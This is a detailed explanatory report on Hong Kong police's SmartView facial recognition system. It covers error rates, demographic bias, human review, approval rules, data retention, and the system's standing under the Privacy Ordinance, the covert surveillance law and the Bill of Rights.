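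| Threshold | Sought people missed | Other people wrongly matched, with a watchlist of 18,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 6% | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 8% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 11% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 13% | 1 in 20,000 |

The false match rates are rough estimates. At a threshold of 55, there were only seven false alerts, all caused by three people, so one more lookalike among the volunteers could have changed the rate a lot.

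The miss rates are probably too low for an ordinary street, because the weather was sunny and the organisers had asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. University of Cambridge researchers tested the Essex system, also at a threshold of 55, with 188 actors who walked past police vans in Chelmsford. It identified only about half of those on the watchlist, although false matches were extremely rare, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Corsight's software missed about a tenth of the people in one test and about half in the other. The Cambridge result is probably the better guide to how a camera high on a Hong Kong lamppost would perform.

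The US institute NIST reports far lower error rates when algorithms search large collections of photographs. In its July 2024 results, one of NEC's algorithms missed 0.15 percent of people, at a setting where one in 1,000 searches for someone absent from the collection gave a false match, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). The technology is still improving. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reported that it came first in most scenarios in the August 2026 round, which included a collection of 12 million people, and that it had cut its errors in matching visa and border photographs by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry.

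But NIST cautioned in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) that its low error rates came mostly from excellent pictures of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Side views are much harder to match. The most accurate algorithm in one NIST test with side-view photographs missed 5.89 percent of people, according to *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a page by Neurotechnology, another software maker. SmartView's street pictures therefore probably limit its accuracy more than its algorithm does.

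### How a low error rate can produce many errors

The following example shows why a low false match rate may not be enough. Its inputs are all assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates of how SmartView performs.

Suppose the police run live alerts on 1,000 cameras and each camera captures 5,000 faces a day, so the system checks 5 million faces daily. If one innocent passer-by in 100,000 sets off an alert, officers receive 50 false alerts a day. Suppose also that people the police are looking for pass the cameras ten times a day, and the software identifies them nine times. Officers then receive 59 alerts a day, and only nine of them, about 15 percent, are correct.

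| Assumed false match rate | False alerts a day | Correct alerts a day | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 9 | 15% |
| 1 in 300,000 | 17 | 9 | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 | 9 | 64% |

The number of sought people in the crowd matters just as much. If they passed the cameras 1,000 times a day instead of ten, the same software would catch 900 of those passes, and about 95 percent of its alerts would be right even at the worst rate in the table.

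A longer watchlist gives each passer-by more faces to be mistaken for. The National Physical Laboratory assumes that the false match rate rises roughly in proportion to the length of the list. With the same software and threshold, a search for one missing child would therefore produce far fewer false alerts than a search for 18,000 suspects.

### What British police have recorded

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) has published the most detailed figures. In *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the Met reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025. The system produced 2,077 alerts in that period, according to Jacques's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (2025). The Met's deployment log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), lists 240 deployments from 6 January to 31 August.

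| Force and period | Faces | Alerts | Confirmed false alerts | Per face | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | About 1 in 300,000 | 0.48% |
| Met, January to August 2026 | About 4 million | 2,372 | 13 | About 1 in 308,000 | 0.55% |
| Essex, 2026, after the pause | 353,000 | 173 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Biometric Update's *Essex police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports zero false alerts from 353,000 faces scanned. That is a good result, but the true rate could still be above zero. A system that wrongly flagged one person in 118,000 would have about a 5 percent chance of producing no false alerts across that many faces.

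The Met describes its false alert rate as 0.0003 percent, which is the ten false alerts divided by all the faces scanned. This is the chance that the system wrongly flags someone who walks past. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know the chance that a person the system has flagged is the wrong one. That is the ten false alerts divided by the total number of alerts, or 0.48 percent, more than a thousand times as high.

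The gap used to be much larger. University of Essex researchers examined six of the Met's early live trials and found that 81 percent of the people the system flagged were false matches. The police put the error rate at about one in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Stakeholders split on London police use of public facial recognition*.

By either measure, live facial recognition has since become much more accurate. Across England and Wales, false alerts outnumbered true ones every year from 2017 to 2020, but the reverse has been true every year since 2022, according to Police Professional's *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*. The 81 percent figure is no longer typical of current systems.

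A far larger share of alerts are also correct in London than in the worked example, even though London's false match rate is about the same as in the table's middle row. The main reason is that the Met finds sought people much more often, with about one true alert for every 1,700 faces, compared with about one for every 560,000 in the example. The Met uses watchlists of roughly 17,000 to 18,000 pictures and mostly sends its cameras to crime hotspots for a few hours. If the Hong Kong police ran alerts all day for a handful of people, a larger share of their alerts could be wrong even with equally good software.

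A low false match rate can mean little by itself. In a trial, London's railway police scanned more than 500,000 faces with only one false match, but the system led directly to no arrests, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). The closest British parallel to SmartView is the Met's six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, which used cameras mounted on lampposts and similar structures. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

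The police figures also have gaps. The Metropolitan Police log for January to August 2026 includes nearly 40 alerts that the force counted as true but had not confirmed. Even if all of these were wrong, only about 2 percent of alerts would have been false. The larger gap is the miss rate, the share of people on the watchlist who walked past without an alert. Only tests with volunteers can measure it.

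### Differences by sex, age and ethnicity

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) found large differences between groups. It tested the Cognitec software that British police use to search the Police National Database, a national store of police records. In 3,914 searches, the person in the picture was not in a test database of about 180,000 faces, so every match was false. These were the results at a threshold of 0.8, on Cognitec's own scale:

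| Group | Searches that gave a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Men | 1.5% |
| Women | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |
| Aged 21 to 29 | 5.2% |
| Aged 42 to 76 | 0.1% |

Asian people were about 100 times as likely as white people to produce a false match. At a stricter threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches for any group, but it missed 13 percent of Black people, 9 percent of white people and 2 percent of Asian people.

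In this test, "Asian" meant Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi or any other Asian background. The results are relevant to Hong Kong's South Asian residents but of little use for judging errors among the Chinese majority, because the laboratory gave no separate figure for East Asian faces.

The best-known evidence on East Asian faces comes from *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), in which Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of NIST examined 189 algorithms. False matches were generally most common for East Asian, East African and West African faces, and least common for Eastern European ones. But several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, probably because developers train their software mostly on faces from their own region. If SmartView's software comes from a mainland company, it may work well for most Hong Kong residents and less well for the city's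 South Asian, African and white minorities. Software from elsewhere could have the opposite problem. The police have not named the supplier, so residents can't tell which applies.

Evidence from live systems is mixed. The National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant differences between groups for Corsight's software at a threshold of 55, but only three people caused false alerts, so the test could have detected only a very large difference. At thresholds of 50 and below, the differences were significant, and Black women had the most false alerts. Liberty Investigates reported that the Cambridge researchers looked at correct matches and found that the system was more likely to identify Black people on the watchlist than people from other groups, and more likely to identify men than women. This is a different kind of unfairness, because the system would be more likely to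 miss a white suspect.

In London, eight of the ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 were of Black people. The Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If half were, eight or more of the ten false alerts would be of Black people by chance about 5 percent of the time. If three in ten were, it would happen about once in 600 times. The Met's explanation is therefore plausible only if Black people made up around half of the crowd, well above their share of London's population.

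There is little evidence of how accurate the software is for some of the people the Hong Kong police mention most often. Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* pointed out that the British test data under-represent people aged 12 to 18 and leave out younger children. The oldest volunteer was 76, so the data can't show how well the software would find a lost six-year-old or someone in their eighties with dementia.

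### Why a bigger search finds more lookalikes

In a retrospective search, the number of false matches grows with the number of faces in the chosen footage:

expected false matches = chance of a false match per comparison × number of faces searched

The National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight's software with a watchlist of 180,000 faces and a threshold of 55. People not on the watchlist set off an alert 0.17 percent of the times they passed the camera, or about one false match per 100 million comparisons. Suppose, for illustration, that SmartView did equally well.

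An officer who searched 20 cameras over three hours might cover 20,000 faces, and the chance that the search would produce a false match would be about one in 5,000. A search of 1,000 cameras over 180 days, with 5,000 faces per camera each day, would cover 900 million faces and produce about nine false matches. At a threshold of 45, the same search would produce about 60 false matches. SmartView could probably do the larger search only if it keeps an index of faces.

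Some or all of the nine false matches could be of the same person, such as a lookalike who passes a camera on the way to work every morning. To an investigator, these repeated matches would look like a consistent trail and seem more convincing than a single match, though they would be no more accurate. In the British test, a few people caused all the false alerts.

Hong Kong's population may make this worse. The National Physical Laboratory found that most false matches were between people of the same sex and ethnic group. Its database had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white faces, but more than nine in ten Hong Kong residents are Chinese, so a search there for a Chinese suspect would include proportionally more people who could be mistaken for the suspect.

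The suspect may also not be in the footage. In the Cognitec test, when the laboratory set no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. But without a threshold the software always returns somebody, so if the right person is absent, the top result is the stranger who looks most like them.

### Does a human check catch the mistakes?

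The Hong Kong police's main safeguard against false matches is the human review that Zhao reported. It helps, but less than it might seem, because people are bad at comparing unfamiliar faces.

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues gave people a photograph and a list of similar faces chosen by software, and asked whether the same person was on the list. Participants were wrong more than half the time when the photographs were of adults, and over 60 percent of the time when they were of children. Passport officers who used such a system every day did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate, so intensive training or careful selection can help, but practice alone doesn't seem to.

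The task is hard because the software has already removed the faces a person could easily reject, so a false match is usually someone who looks a lot like the suspect. The study's photographs were also passport pictures, which are usually much clearer than CCTV footage.

In London, officers' checks caught some false matches. According to the Metropolitan Police, the system there wrongly flagged ten people in the year to September 2025, and officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Nobody was arrested because of a false alert. But in an earlier case, officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after a false match, even though he showed them identity documents, according to SE Londoner's *Live facial recognition*.

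A false match can have more serious consequences after a retrospective search, because the person is not there to show an identity card and the match may become the basis of an investigation. The Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false matches, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. We can't calculate an error rate from this count, because nobody knows how many searches American police have made or how many wrongful arrests never became public.

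In one of the best-known cases, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. Software had matched a poor still from the shop's security video with his old driving licence photograph. Police then showed his picture, among others, to a security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft, and she picked him out.

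In that case, people did review the match. But the contractor's choice added very little evidence, because the software had already selected Williams for looking like the man in the video, and asking a person to judge the resemblance mostly repeated the same test. A travel record, the location of a phone or a stolen item in the suspect's possession would be a better check, because none of them depends on appearance.

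## Who can run a search, and what happens to the data?

The police say that only a few trained officers can use SmartView to search for a face, that a supervisor must approve each use beforehand, and that people assess each result. They also say they log every operation and review it for compliance with the rules, Zhao reported. The police described most of these steps in their statement to the Global Times on 18 November.

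The supervisor must be an inspector or above, as The Star's *Hong Kong police to enable AI facial recognition on CCTV network* (2026) also reports. According to the Chinese version of the anoni.net digest, Sing Tao and The Standard reported from the 5 November briefing that a request must also pass an internal two-part test.

The rules are the Hong Kong Police Force's own. The force promises a "comprehensive and robust" internal guideline on its SmartView page but does not include the text there, so outsiders know the rules only from short summaries.

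### Operators and approvers

Limiting the number of operators mainly protects people against misuse by individual officers. If everyone in the force could search for a face, some officers might look up a former partner or a neighbour. With a small group, the police can train every operator properly and more easily trace who ran a search.

The police have not said how many officers are in the group or which units they work in. The HK$4 billion budget includes only about HK$1 million for training officers, which is consistent with a small group. But a small group could still run many searches if any detective can ask a trained colleague to run one.

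The approval rule is older than the face-matching function. Biometric Update's *Hong Kong police are integrating CCTV with Beijing's Sharp Eyes project* reports that in 2025 investigators could already view relevant clips in the system if an inspector or above authorised it. The police have set the same minimum rank for face searches as for viewing ordinary footage, although a face search can cover far more people in far less time.

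The government's early promises suggested a higher rank than inspector. In July 2024 Chris Tang, the Secretary for Security, said that officers would need approval from senior officers to view footage, Ma reported. Inspectors rank above sergeants but below chief inspectors and superintendents, and many lead small teams of detectives.

The best argument for letting lower-ranking officers approve searches is speed. In the October trial, the police found a missing person in their eighties about an hour and a half after the report. If officers had needed a superintendent's approval in the middle of the night, they might have lost much of that time. The argument is much weaker for a retrospective search in a months-old burglary case, where a day's wait would rarely matter. The police could require a higher rank for searches that aren't urgent, but none of the reports mentions such a rule.

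It is also unclear whether the inspector who approves a search can be the head of the team requesting it. That inspector would know the case well but would also want to solve it, so an approver from another unit would be more independent.

The police also have not said how long an approval lasts. This matters most for live alerts, which could run for weeks on a single approval, whereas a retrospective search ends once the officer has the results.

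### The two-part test

The first part of the test is whether the police need to use SmartView at all. The second is whether the chosen cameras and times fit the purpose of the investigation.

The second part could do a lot to protect passers-by, because a narrower search covers fewer innocent people and produces fewer false matches. After a robbery at 3 pm, for example, it would let an officer search nearby cameras for that afternoon, but not a thousand cameras for a month.

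The first part is harder to interpret. The Chinese wording suggests that there must be no alternative to SmartView. Read literally, this would rule out many searches, because detectives can still collect footage from its owners and watch it themselves, as they did before 2024. But the police want facial recognition largely because that work takes so long. In practice, the test is probably whether SmartView is a reasonable way to get the evidence, which is much easier to satisfy.

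As reported, neither part of the test depends on how serious the offence is, so a search for someone suspected of a minor theft could pass if the cameras and times were well chosen. The test also contains nothing about sensitive places, such as the entrance to a clinic or a church, where a match can reveal something private about a person.

The police have also described the permitted uses in two ways. ID Tech quoted a superintendent as saying police would activate facial recognition only to investigate crimes or search for high-risk missing people, according to *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme*. Sing Tao and The Standard reported a broader list, which also includes national security and public order. The broader list may describe SmartView as a whole and the narrower one only its face matching. If so, officers could use the cameras to manage a crowd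 but not the software to identify people in it. The police have not published a rule setting this limit.

Little is also known about which photographs officers can search with. For a missing person, the family supplies one. For suspects, an officer said in July 2025 that the police could enter a person's "identity or facial features", RTHK reported. Face-matching software needs a photograph, so if the police had only an identity, someone would have to find a photograph of that person. The police have not said whether they can take photographs from arrest records, identity card files or social media.

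### After the search

Logging discourages misuse because officers know that a search leaves a record. It can also help the police investigate complaints. But its value depends on how well the entries are reviewed. If an officer looks up a neighbour under a real case number, the entry looks normal, and a reviewer would have to compare it with the case file to notice anything wrong.

The police have not said who reviews the logs, how many entries they check or what happens to an officer who breaks the rules. They have also not said how long they keep the logs. If they deleted the logs after six months, along with the face data, they could not investigate a complaint about a search made the year before.

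The human assessment is meant to stop officers from acting on a similarity score alone. People often misjudge unfamiliar faces, so the promise to use other methods of investigation is a stronger safeguard than this assessment. In a retrospective search, detectives have time to check phone records or interview witnesses.

A live alert gives officers much less time. If the software flags a suspect at a station, they may have only a few minutes before the person boards a train. They can compare the two pictures, but they can do little further investigation without approaching the person. It is unclear whether the police count a street stop as "further action" that needs other evidence first.

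If a case goes to trial, the defence can question how the police identified the suspect. But if officers stop someone by mistake and let them go, that person may never learn that the software caused the stop.

### How long the police keep the data

| Data | How long the police keep it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary footage | 30 or 31 days |
| Footage copied for an investigation | No limit announced |
| Facial recognition data | Up to 180 days |
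| Watchlist photographs | Not announced |
| Logs of searches | Not announced |

The police told the Global Times that they keep footage for 31 days. The news site HK01 and ID Tech also reported a maximum of 31 days, while Hong Kong Free Press and Sing Tao reported 30. The police said both limits follow the city's privacy laws, but the Privacy Ordinance sets no fixed number of days, so the police chose the numbers themselves.

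The Security Bureau told legislators in a February 2024 paper that the system would automatically delete footage after 30 days, but that officers could copy anything useful for a criminal investigation, Hong Kong Free Press reported. This exception is necessary because many cases take more than a month to reach court.

Sing Tao and The Standard reported a broader exception from the November briefing, which lets the police keep data for longer when this is in the public interest. The reports do not say who decides this, whether there is a final deadline, or whether the exception covers face data as well as footage. It may just be another way of describing the copies for investigations, but "public interest" could cover much more than evidence in a particular case. In the 18 November statement, as Zhao reported it, the police said they would keep personal data from SmartView for no more than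 six months and did not mention the exception.

The police can keep face data about six times as long as footage. According to Sing Tao, they argued that the data takes up little space, that some crimes are old, and that keeping the data longer makes investigations more effective and better value for money.

Face templates do take up little space. If 1,000 cameras each captured 5,000 faces a day and the system kept a two-kilobyte template of each face, the templates would take up less than two terabytes after 180 days. A month of video from the same cameras would take up about 1,300 terabytes. But this doesn't show that the police need to keep the templates.

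A better reason for keeping the data is that victims may report an offence late and detectives may take months to identify a suspect. But this doesn't explain why the limit is 180 days, since data from the day of a year-old crime would already have been deleted. The police could support their choice by publishing how many cases depend on evidence that is two, four or six months old.

### Whose faces are in the 180-day data?

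HK01, citing unnamed sources, reported that the police can use the 180-day data to find out when and where a person they searched for appeared, and on which camera, even after the footage is gone. This could mean that the police can only look up the results of searches they made while they still had the footage, or that they can start a new search months later for someone who was not a suspect at the time.

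Suppose a shop is robbed on 1 March 2027. By early April the system has deleted the footage, apart from a few clips that detectives copied from cameras near the shop. On 1 July a witness names a suspect, and the police want to know where else that person went on the day of the robbery. Whether they can find out depends on what the system has kept.

| What the system keeps for 180 days | Whose data this includes | Can the police trace the suspect in July? |
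|---|---|---|
| Only the results of approved searches | People the police searched for, and anyone the software mistook for them | No, because nobody had searched for the suspect |
| Templates of all faces in the footage officers searched | Everyone who appears in that footage | Only if an earlier search covered a camera the suspect passed |
| Templates of all faces from cameras where the software runs continuously | Everyone who passes those cameras | Yes, on those cameras, until late August |

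So a new search in July would need stored templates of passers-by. This is an inference; the police have not said that they keep any.

However, the reasons the police gave for the 180-day limit suggest that they can search the stored data for new suspects. They cited old crimes, which are a much better reason to keep the data if the police can search it this way. They also cited storage, but the results of past searches would take up so little space that they would hardly need to mention it.

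But the police have also said that officers would activate facial recognition only for particular purposes, and that the force lacks the computing power to run it on every camera. If "facial recognition" includes both computing templates and comparing them, the system can't be building an index of everyone. The second row of the table fits both sets of statements fairly well. If that row is correct, the police would hold the faces of many people they never looked for, but only from the cameras and times that officers searched.

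The anoni.net community noted in its digest that press reports up to 8 November did not say whether the 180-day limit applies only to data on people the police searched for or to data on everyone who passes a camera. According to Zhao, the statement of 18 November sets the limit for "facial recognition data" without defining the term. The police do not seem to have answered the question since.

If the system keeps only search results, most residents will never be in the data. If it keeps a face template of everyone the cameras capture, the police have a record of up to six months of many residents' movements past those cameras, including residents who are not suspected of anything. The templates have no names attached, but an officer with someone's photograph could use it to find that person's movements.

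How long the system can keep a record also depends on when the 180 days begin. If they begin with the search, and an officer searches month-old footage, the system could keep a record of where someone was until about seven months after the person was filmed.

### The privacy assessment and the security audit

A privacy impact assessment examines how a system could affect people's privacy, ideally before the system is in use. The Hong Kong Police Force says it hired an independent consultancy to carry one out, and a consultancy to assess and audit the system's security. Its SmartView page does not name the consultancies or include either report or a summary.

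The page describes the privacy assessment as covering the installation of CCTV in public places, which is a different subject from matching faces or connecting a mall's cameras. The consultants may also have considered these, since the police said at the November briefing that they based their operating procedures on an independent privacy assessment and discussions with the Privacy Commissioner. The newspaper am730 also reported that a third party had reviewed the plan to connect malls. But without the reports, outsiders cannot tell whether the consultants examined the 180-day limit or recommended changes that the police rejected.

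The security audit covers a different risk, that someone breaks in or leaks the data. A breach would be serious because people can change a stolen password but not their face. Chan (陳) reported that, according to Senior Superintendent Leung Ming-leung, SmartView's information security meets the government's highest standard.

The police have a good reason not to publish the full audit, since it might show attackers where the system is weak. That reason applies much less to the privacy assessment, which they could publish with any sensitive technical details removed.

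### Checks from outside the police

Police Commissioner Joe Chow said officers must not abuse the system or use it at will, and that it follows a principle of checks and balances, according to Sing Tao Daily's *警方銳眼AI人面辨識啟動在即 周一鳴強調成效與私隱保障並重* (2026). But the police run nearly all the checks they have described. The main exceptions are the consultants they hired and the Privacy Commissioner, whom they consulted.

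The Privacy Commissioner can also act without an invitation, and did so on 13 November, three days before the police switched on facial recognition in SmartView. The Commissioner's office opened a compliance check into face-recognition gates at Laguna City, a private housing estate, according to *Facial recognition gates at Hong Kong's Laguna City* (2026), and said that more than 8,000 households might be affected. Advice before a launch can improve the rules, but only a later inspection can show whether officers follow them, and there is no public sign that the office has opened a similar check into SmartView's face matching.

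People who have been filmed, including tourists, can ask the police for a copy of the data held about them. The police can refuse if providing it would be likely to hinder the detection of crime. The anoni.net community says it is unclear whether such a request covers facial recognition data.

The police could also publish figures. The anoni.net community suggested counts of searches, cases solved, missing people found, and requests that supervisors refused. The last figure would be especially useful, because if inspectors approved thousands of requests and refused none, their approval might be a formality. Chow's reason for keeping the system's limits secret does not apply to these figures, because a yearly count of searches and refusals would not help anyone hide from a camera.

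## What does Hong Kong law allow?

No Hong Kong ordinance appears to authorise or restrict police facial recognition specifically. The Hong Kong Police Force promises "strict compliance with relevant laws" on its SmartView page but does not name those laws. The government's February 2026 paper for the Legislative Council cited no statute as a basis for identifying people on camera. Zhou reported that the police were still weighing the legal framework in October. They switched on facial recognition a month later without announcing any new law.

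The likely legal basis is the general duty of the police, under the Police Force Ordinance, to take lawful measures to prevent and detect crime and to protect life. Anyone may look at people in a street, so the government can argue that officers need no special power to film there or to analyse the footage with software. But the duty covers only lawful measures, and whether a measure is lawful depends mostly on the Privacy Ordinance and the Bill of Rights.

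### Is a face in the street personal data?

Hong Kong's *Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance* (October 2022 version) binds the government, including the police. It defines personal data as information that relates to a living person, makes it reasonably practicable to identify that person, and is in a form someone can access or process. *Guidance on the Use of CCTV Surveillance* (2025), from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD), classes camera footage sharp enough to identify people as personal data.

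In *Eastweek Publisher v Privacy Commissioner* (2000), however, the Court of Appeal held that a magazine had not collected a woman's personal data by photographing her in the street for a fashion article, because it did not know who she was and had no interest in finding out. The judges held that collection means compiling information about someone the collector has identified or wants to identify.

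The police could use this ruling to argue that they do not collect the data of passers-by. An officer searching for one robber does not care who the other 20,000 people in the footage are. The argument is fairly good for a live alert system that immediately deletes everyone else's template. It is much weaker if the police store the templates, because the only reason to keep a stranger's template for months is that they might want to find that person later.

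The Ordinance has no special category for biometric data, so the same general rules cover a face template and a phone number. The PCPD still treats faces as sensitive, and gave this as its reason for asking the managers of the Laguna City estate for more information about their face-recognition gates. According to the anoni.net community, the PCPD's guidance on biometric data, last revised in 2020, advises organisations to turn images into templates quickly, delete the originals and store the templates in a form that is hard to turn back into pictures. If the police keep photographs of faces in their 180-day data, as one press account reports, they are keeping images of a kind that the PCPD advises organisations to delete.

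### The six principles

The core of the Ordinance is a set of six data protection principles.

| Principle | What it requires | Can the crime or security exemption lift it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collection | Collect only what is necessary, by lawful and fair means, and tell people why | No, but the police may leave out a notice that would defeat the purpose |
| 2. Accuracy and retention | Keep data accurate, and no longer than necessary | No |
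| 3. Use | Get consent before using data for a new purpose | Yes |
| 4. Security | Protect data from leaks and misuse | No |
| 5. Openness | Let people find out what kinds of data an organisation holds, and why | No |
| 6. Access | Let people see and correct their own data | Yes |

Fighting crime is clearly a lawful purpose for collecting data, so the argument about collection is over how much the police collect. A narrower search is easier to defend as "not excessive".

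The collection principle also requires organisations to tell people what their data will be used for and what classes of people may receive it. Once a mall's cameras feed SmartView, an ordinary notice that does not mention the police seems to fall short of this requirement, although the police concluded otherwise. Organisations need not give notice if doing so would be likely to hinder crime prevention. But the police put up notices near their own cameras, and the press has already named the first four malls, so a mall notice seems unlikely to reveal anything new.

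The retention principle does not specify how many days data may be kept. Zhao reported that the police promise to keep data only as long as necessary, which closely follows the principle's wording. Section 26 of the Ordinance adds a duty to erase data that is no longer needed, unless keeping it is in the public interest. The police probably took the "public interest" exception they mentioned at the November briefing from this section. Breaking section 26 without a reasonable excuse is an offence, although breaking a principle is not in itself one. The Privacy Commissioner cannot prosecute that offence, so the Department of Justice would have to bring any case.

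Accuracy matters most after a false match, when officers who have good reason to think the match is wrong must correct the record, stop using it or erase it. The security principle also covers data that nobody can practically read, so the police must protect facial templates even though people can't interpret the numbers in them.

The openness principle is the hardest for the police to satisfy, because the crime and security exemptions do not apply to it. The SmartView page lists the programme's purposes but mentions neither facial recognition nor how long the police keep face data. Even if press briefings and the police's general privacy policy make up for these omissions, as the police could argue, it is still unclear whose faces are in the 180-day data, which is a basic fact about the kind of data the police hold.

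### What the exemptions lift, and who decides

Section 58 of the Privacy Ordinance covers crime, and section 57 covers security, defence and international relations. Both can exempt data from the principles on use and access, and from the related right to a copy of one's data. The PCPD's table of exemptions gives the same scope. Each section applies only where following the rule would be likely to harm the purpose, such as catching an offender, so neither is a general exemption for the police.

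The organisation that holds the data makes this judgement first. If the police ask a building manager for a recording, for example, the manager decides whether the crime exemption allows the handover. The Commissioner can review that decision after a complaint. In court, the manager can defend it by showing that they had reasonable grounds to believe a refusal would have hindered the police.

In security cases, the Chief Executive or the Chief Secretary for Administration can sign a certificate that counts as evidence that the exemption was needed. They can also use the certificate to direct the Commissioner not to inspect or investigate, and the Commissioner must obey. Safeguarding national security is one of SmartView's stated purposes, so the government could use such a certificate to stop the outside regulator from examining a case.

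The crime exemption may not cover the mall connections. The PCPD gives the example of police asking for recordings during a criminal investigation, whereas a permanent feed sends them pictures of every shopper before anyone has reported a crime. The best counterargument is that malls already use their cameras to prevent crime, so sending the pictures to the police serves the same or a directly related purpose and needs no exemption.

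A separate exemption, section 63C, can apply to searches for missing people. It lifts the rules on notices and new uses of personal data where they would hinder efforts to identify someone in a life-threatening situation or to carry out an emergency rescue. It would probably cover a search for a person with dementia who had wandered off on a cold night, but not every search for an adult whose relatives want to find them.

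### Does face matching need the Commissioner's consent?

The Ordinance also restricts "matching procedures", which are automated comparisons of data about ten or more people, collected for one purpose, with data about the same people collected for another, where the result could support action against any of them. An organisation needs consent from every person concerned or from the Commissioner, unless the Commissioner has approved that class of procedure or a listed ordinance permits it. The 2022 text lists no ordinances. Sections 57 and 58 do not lift this requirement.

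Checking footage against a watchlist of ten or more suspects closely resembles this. The software might compare arrest photographs with footage that a mall recorded for its own security, and a match could lead to an arrest.

The main argument against applying the rule is that it requires both sets of data to be about the same people, as when a welfare office checks its claimants against tax records. Face matching compares a few suspects with a crowd made up almost entirely of other people. A search for one person would also seem to fall outside the rule, which requires at least ten.

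No known ruling settles whether the police need the Commissioner's consent, and the police have not said whether they applied for it. If they do need it, the Commissioner would have to decide on their application within 45 days, considering the public interest, any practicable alternative and whether the people concerned would be told.

### What the Commissioner has said

The PCPD issued its CCTV guidance on 27 October 2025, about a year before the launch, along with advice on cameras in drones and vehicles (PCPD, *Privacy Commissioner's Office Issues New Guidance and Leaflets*, 2025). It calls for "strong justification" for facial recognition and for tracking individuals, because the public does not normally expect either. It also advises organisations to look for less intrusive alternatives, assess a system's effect on privacy before using it, and consult the people affected where practicable.

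The guidance is good evidence of how the regulator interprets the collection principle, but it is not law, and ignoring it is not in itself a breach. It makes no general exception for the police, though it mentions that a separate ordinance governs covert surveillance by law enforcement.

At the November briefing, the police said their lawyers and the PCPD had both judged the mall connections lawful. According to the anoni.net community, the broadcaster i-CABLE quoted an officer as saying the Commissioner had told the police there was "completely no problem" with the law or regulation.

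The officer's remark does not necessarily contradict the guidance, because it was about connecting the malls' cameras. Connecting them can be lawful even if face matching on those cameras still needs a strong justification. The remark, as reported, also does not show that the Commissioner approved the 180-day storage.

The anoni.net community had found no statement from the PCPD itself by 8 November, although it could not open the press release page on the office's website. The later launch coverage doesn't include one either. The public therefore knows the PCPD's view of SmartView only from the police, whom the PCPD regulates. By contrast, the PCPD itself announced its check on Laguna City's gates before the estate started using them. The PCPD may have advised the police privately and seen no need to say more, but publishing that advice would show what it covered.

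### Why the covert surveillance law probably does not apply

Hong Kong has a much stricter law for covert surveillance. The *Interception of Communications and Surveillance Ordinance* (2016), in force since 2006, prohibits officers from carrying it out without authorisation. Either a judge from a designated panel or a senior officer gives that authorisation, depending on the type of surveillance, according to CLIC's online legal guide, *Covert surveillance and inception of communication*. An independent commissioner oversees the system, and the first was a Court of Appeal judge, according to *Public Order*, a chapter of a Hong Kong government yearbook.

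A 2006 paper by the Hong Kong Legislative Council sets out the definition in the bill. Covert surveillance is systematic surveillance with a device, for a specific investigation or operation, that meets three conditions:

- The person has a reasonable expectation of privacy.
- Officers act in a way calculated to keep the person unaware.
- The surveillance is likely to produce private information about the person.

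A live alert for a named suspect is systematic and serves a specific investigation. It could also reveal private information, such as weekly visits to a clinic. It is less clear whether officers keep the suspect unaware, because the police have announced the system but connected cameras might not carry a SmartView notice.

The main obstacle is that, under section 2(2) of the ordinance, people have no expectation of privacy for anything they do in a public place, except for words they speak, write or read there. A street is clearly a public place, and the open areas of a mall probably are too.

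This made more sense in 2006, when following someone across the city took a team of officers. Software can now reconstruct months of a person's movements if the system has stored the data, which reveals far more than any single sighting. But the ordinance's wording leaves judges little room to extend it to SmartView. Police therefore need authorisation under the ordinance to hide a camera in a suspect's office, but only an inspector's approval under their own rules to follow the same suspect through hundreds of street cameras.

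### The Bill of Rights

Article 14 of the Hong Kong Bill of Rights protects people from "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with their privacy. It binds the government and public authorities, including the police. It matters because Hong Kong has no general privacy statute or common-law right to privacy, according to Legal 500, a guide to lawyers and legal systems. The guide also found no case in which a Hong Kong court had applied the constitutional protection against a private company, so Article 14 is of little use against a mall operator.

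A court would first ask whether the police had interfered with anyone's privacy and whether they had a clear enough legal basis. It would then apply four steps, which the Court of Final Appeal set out in *Hysan Development v Town Planning Board* (2016):

1. The measure must have a legitimate aim.
2. It must have a rational connection to that aim.
3. It must go no further than reasonably necessary.
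4. It must strike a fair balance between the benefit to society and the burden on individuals.

The government has to justify the measure. No Hong Kong court appears to have applied this test to police facial recognition.

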